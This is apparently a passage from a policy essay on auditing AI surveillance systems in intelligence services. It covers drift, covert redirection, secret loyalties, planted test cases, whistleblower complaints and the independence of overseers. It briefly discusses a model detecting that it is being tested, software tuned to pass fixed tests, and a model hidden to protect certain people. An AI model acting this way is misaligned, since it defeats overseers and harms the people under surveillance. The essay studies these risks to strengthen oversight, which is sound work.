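Slow drift is easy to miss in quarterly figures. Suppose trade delegates make up 20 per cent of the people a counter-espionage system flags, and their share rises by one percentage point every quarter. If the inspector samples 400 flagged people each time, chance alone will typically change the figure by about three points between quarters, so the rise will look like noise. After two years the share is 28 per cent, and chance is unlikely to explain an eight-point difference. The inspector should therefore compare each result with the original baseline as well as with the previous quarter.

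This comparison is the best way to catch a feedback loop, and it would also reveal a redirection that affected many people. But the totals would barely change if someone redirected the system against a dozen rivals, or if a secret loyalty protected a few people. A real change in the threat, such as a foreign service recruiting more trade delegates, could also produce the same pattern as drift, and the inspector would have to read some of the files to tell the two apart. Sorting people by religion or politics also requires sensitive data that the service may have no right to hold, in which case the inspector might have to do the sorting separately and then delete the result.

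### Planted cases and old cases

An inspector can also test the system with invented cases for which the right answer is known. For example, it should flag a fictional engineer who meets a foreign intelligence officer, but ignore a fictional student who organises a march. If it flags the student, it may have drifted from its mandate. The inspector can also submit pairs of files that differ only in the person's party or employer, to check whether the system has been redirected against one group.

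Planted cases can catch a secret loyalty only if one of them triggers it, which is why the auditors in the experiments did badly when they didn't know whom a model served. If a model protects the associates of one politician out of 500, an inspector who tests 20 names has a 4 per cent chance of including the right one. Software can easily test all 500. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about five names will look suspicious by accident, and a second round with new files should clear most of those. But the inspector would still miss a loyalty to a company, a foreign official or anyone else not on the list.

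The inspector shouldn't put fictional suspects into the live archive, because an analyst might ask the police to arrest one, or a real person with the same name. A sealed copy of the system is safer, but its settings or data may differ from the original's, and a capable model might detect the test. The inspector should also replace the test cases regularly, or the service could adjust the software to pass them without changing how it handles other cases.

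When a new version of the model arrives, the service can run both the old and new versions on a fixed set of, say, 2,000 past files and list the files that only one version flags for human review. If there are 60, an inspector can read them all in a few days. If 45 of those concern trade delegates who had never been flagged before, someone should ask what changed. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so the service should first run the old version several times to see how much its results vary.

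Re-running old cases is a good way to detect drift that comes with an update, or a redirection that someone has hidden in one. It misses a secret loyalty that the old and new versions share, because their results will match. It also misses drift in the incoming data, because the old files stay the same. If the analysts who first handled those files were biased, a new version that corrects the bias may at first look faulty.

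### Police patrols and fire alarms

All of these checks require an inspector to look before anyone has complained. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "police-patrol" oversight. They contrasted it with "fire alarms", rules that let citizens and interest groups bring a problem to the legislature's attention. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it held few systematic reviews. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress preferred alarms and had good reason to. Legislators who patrol spend a lot of time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong and examine only a small sample of what agencies do, whereas complaints direct them to violations that somebody cares about.

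The argument for relying on alarms rather than patrols is weaker for security services, because most people under surveillance never find out. A farmer who loses a subsidy will write to his representative, but the organiser of a march won't know that software has ranked her calls. The alarm therefore has to come from people with inside knowledge, such as analysts, engineers or staff at phone companies and AI suppliers. Most of the historical abuses came to light through insiders, journalists, burglars or political opponents rather than patrols. If AI replaces many of the insiders, or if its monitoring of their messages frightens them, oversight bodies will need more patrols.

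Protected complaints can reveal drift and redirection that staff have noticed. They are also perhaps the best hope of finding a secret loyalty, since someone who helped to plant it might confess. They can't reveal what nobody has noticed, such as calls that the system ranked too low for anyone to read.

What happens to a complaint also matters. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the American inspector general's hotline received 318 complaints. Seven people used the "urgent concern" procedure, which can take a complaint to Congress, but none of their complaints had reached Congress by the end of the period. The inspector general decided that three did not meet the legal definition. Two people were not entitled to use the procedure, one withdrew, and one case was still open.

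One of the three rejected complaints alleged that an official had told a subordinate to illegally collect information on Americans. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, witnesses contradicted the complainant's account, no records supported it and no collection took place. If so, rejecting the complaint was reasonable. In another case, the inspector general noted that the complainant had no first-hand knowledge of the officials' intent. Few people who notice something odd in an AI's rankings would have such knowledge. A complaints procedure for monitoring AI should therefore accept an unexplained pattern as enough to start an inquiry, and leave the inspector to test the system.

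Staff also need to believe that they won't lose their jobs for complaining. The same office closed six investigations into alleged reprisals during those six months and partly substantiated one. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023. The claims may well have been weak, but an analyst thinking of complaining will probably notice how long the investigations took.

Overseers also rely on services to report their own mistakes. As with the FBI's definition of a query, this safeguard can fail without anyone hiding anything if the service defines a mistake too narrowly. Canadian law requires the director of the intelligence service, CSIS, to tell the minister when an employee may have acted unlawfully. CSIS took this to cover only offences that prosecutors could take to court. Narcity's *Watchdog raps intelligence service over lack of reporting on possibly illegal acts* says that CSIS's 2023–24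 annual report listed 22 breaches of the Charter, Canada's bill of rights, but the director had reported none of them to the minister under this rule. CSIS adopted a broader interpretation in 2025.

Routine inspections and complaints work better together. If someone complains that political searches look wrong, the inspector knows where to look and can take a sample of 120 instead of 3,000. The inspector can also confirm the complaint without revealing who made it by examining the system during a routine visit.

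### Secrecy, staff and the agency's own data

A foreign spy who stole logs held outside the service would learn whom the service was watching. Services may object to outside logs for this reason, and the risk is serious. To reduce it, the overseer could store only a numbered cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, while the service keeps the text. When the inspector asks for entry 48,211, the service has to produce the text that matches its fingerprint. The fingerprints would be of little use to a thief, provided each entry included some random characters to prevent guessing.

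Governments can also cite secrecy to refuse an overseer who already has clearance. In 2023 the British Foreign Secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. Canada's review agency, NSIRA, can see classified and legally privileged material but not cabinet confidences. If the cabinet discussed changing a system's targets, NSIRA might see the new setting but not the discussion of why the government wanted it.

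Technical experts are scarce, and oversight bodies have to compete for them with companies that pay more and don't require a security clearance. Money is also short. IPCO was allocated £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4 per cent less than the year before, although applications to obtain communications data had risen by 31.5 per cent between 2020 and 2024. It warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. But inspectors don't need to know how to build a language model to compare two ranked lists. Once a specialist has written the software for planted cases, overseers in several countries could share it and add their own files. CTIVD is already allowed to hire outside experts for particular tasks. With a small staff, it would make sense to check the systems that rank people before those that correct grammar.

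A further objection is that inspectors will always depend on data from the agency they inspect, and sometimes that data does not exist. NSIRA could not assess whether Canada's foreign ministry had followed the law on torture risks in one case because the ministry kept such poor records, according to CityNews' *Spy watchdog urges stronger measures to avoid Canadian complicity in torture abroad* (2026). Outside logs and a second count from the storage system would reduce this dependence. A legislature could also set the consequences of missing records. If a service cannot produce a system's mandate or change record, it should have to stop using the system until it can, because otherwise bad record-keeping protects the service from criticism.

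Audits can also discourage proper work, as PCLOB's staff feared had happened at the FBI. But most of the work in this procedure falls to software and inspectors rather than analysts. At ten minutes per query, one person could read 3,000 queries in about 12 weeks, while reading all 100,000 would take about ten people a year. Punishing concealment more severely than honest mistakes would also help. An overseer could measure the problem by giving analysts realistic practice cases in which the law allows a sensitive search and counting how many avoid it.

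### Overseers who depend on the government

The hardest objection to answer is that a government may be able to remove the people who would do these checks. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, and three members of PCLOB, which left the board without a quorum. When House Democrats asked for an investigation of Gabbard's task force that July, the intelligence community had only an acting inspector general.

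Christopher Fox is now the permanent inspector general, but the president chooses who holds the post, subject to the Senate's approval. His office has also moved from a commercial building into several offices on ODNI premises. The move saves money and Fox considers it more convenient for whistleblowers, though a nervous employee might prefer a building where colleagues are less likely to see them. If the agencies' inspectors general can't agree on who should investigate something, they must by law refer the question to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the agency concerned, who might themselves be involved. None of the office's 12 projects under way in March 2026 was described as an audit of AI, although one was a "sensitive inspection" of an unnamed programme.

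The House intelligence committee has since approved a bill that would increase spending on AI and give the inspector general more law enforcement powers, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The new powers would help with fraud cases but wouldn't give his office the technical access it lacks.

A government can weaken an overseer without dismissing it. IPCO gets its money through the Home Secretary, who also signs warrants that its commissioners have to review. Ministers can also disagree with an overseer's findings. In December 2023, CTIVD told the Dutch services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with private companies had no proper legal basis. The ministers thought the existing law was sufficient, so CTIVD wrote to parliament instead in February 2025. A temporary law now makes some of CTIVD's other decisions binding.

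Several arrangements would make removing overseers less effective. Overseers could serve fixed terms and lose their posts only for misconduct, and a deputy from outside the service could take over automatically when a post became empty. Different institutions could appoint the overseers, so that no single official could remove them all. If the logs went to a court as well as to the inspector, they would keep accumulating while the inspector's post was empty, and a later inspector could examine the logs from that period.

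The law could also make a monitoring AI's authorisation lapse if the overseer's post stayed vacant for more than, say, 90 days. A government that wanted to keep the system would then have to appoint someone. It might appoint a loyal friend, or repeal the rule if it had a majority. But repeal would normally require a public vote in the legislature, while a government can leave a post empty by doing nothing.
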